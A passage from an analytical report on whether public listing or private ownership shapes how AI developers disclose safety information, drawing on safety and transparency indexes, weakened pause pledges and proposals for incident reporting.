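Competition has affected both private and listed developers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause by mid-2026. Of the four, only Anthropic and OpenAI were private. The institute's reviewers objected that some of the new policies let a developer relax its safeguards if its competitors had done so.

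Safety disclosure by these companies follows location and local law more closely than ownership. All five American developers in the safety index had published a safety framework by June 2026, and none of the four others had. Of those four, Z.ai and Alibaba were listed, and DeepSeek and Mistral were private. The institute notes that the American companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It also cautions that Chinese developers answer to regulators through filings and technical standards, so they may have less reason to make voluntary public commitments.

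Preparing to list might also make a developer more open. That could have helped Anthropic's grade in June, but Anthropic had also come first in the previous edition, in December 2025, six months before it sent the SEC a draft. xAI's parent was days from listing, yet xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time since the index began, failed to return the survey. The main disclosure that Anthropic had to make in order to list, a long set of risk factors, came out in October, too late for either index.

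### How much so few companies can show

Thirteen companies are too few to detect a modest effect. Their transparency scores vary so widely that randomly dividing the companies into groups of five and eight would typically produce averages about 14 points apart. The gap between listed and private companies was 9 points. The safety index covers only nine companies, and all but Z.ai are also in the transparency index, so it is hardly an independent test.

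OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more about their models' risks than Google and Meta, which are publicly listed. This counts against the strong claim that private ownership regularly keeps developers quiet about safety. Private ownership could still have a smaller effect, which could be hidden because the most safety-minded founders happened to keep their companies private for a long time.

Neither index measures what companies withheld. A developer that publishes 50 pages of test results but leaves out its one serious failure would look more open than one that reports all its results in five pages. The incident dates would help, because they show how long a developer kept a known problem to itself, but the most important dates are missing.

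It may become easier to find out when a developer discovered an incident and when it told the victim. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body, asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up ways of reporting AI incidents. If developers had to record both dates and the government published the records, outsiders could properly compare listed and private companies.

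Anthropic and xAI also allow a better test, because each has now been both private and listed under much the same leaders. Researchers could compare their disclosures before and after listing. New state laws take effect in January 2027, so a rise in Anthropic's disclosures next year could be due to those laws rather than the listing. OpenAI is a useful comparison because it is subject to the same laws and is still private. But if it goes public in the first half of 2027, as it has been planning to, that comparison will last only a few months.
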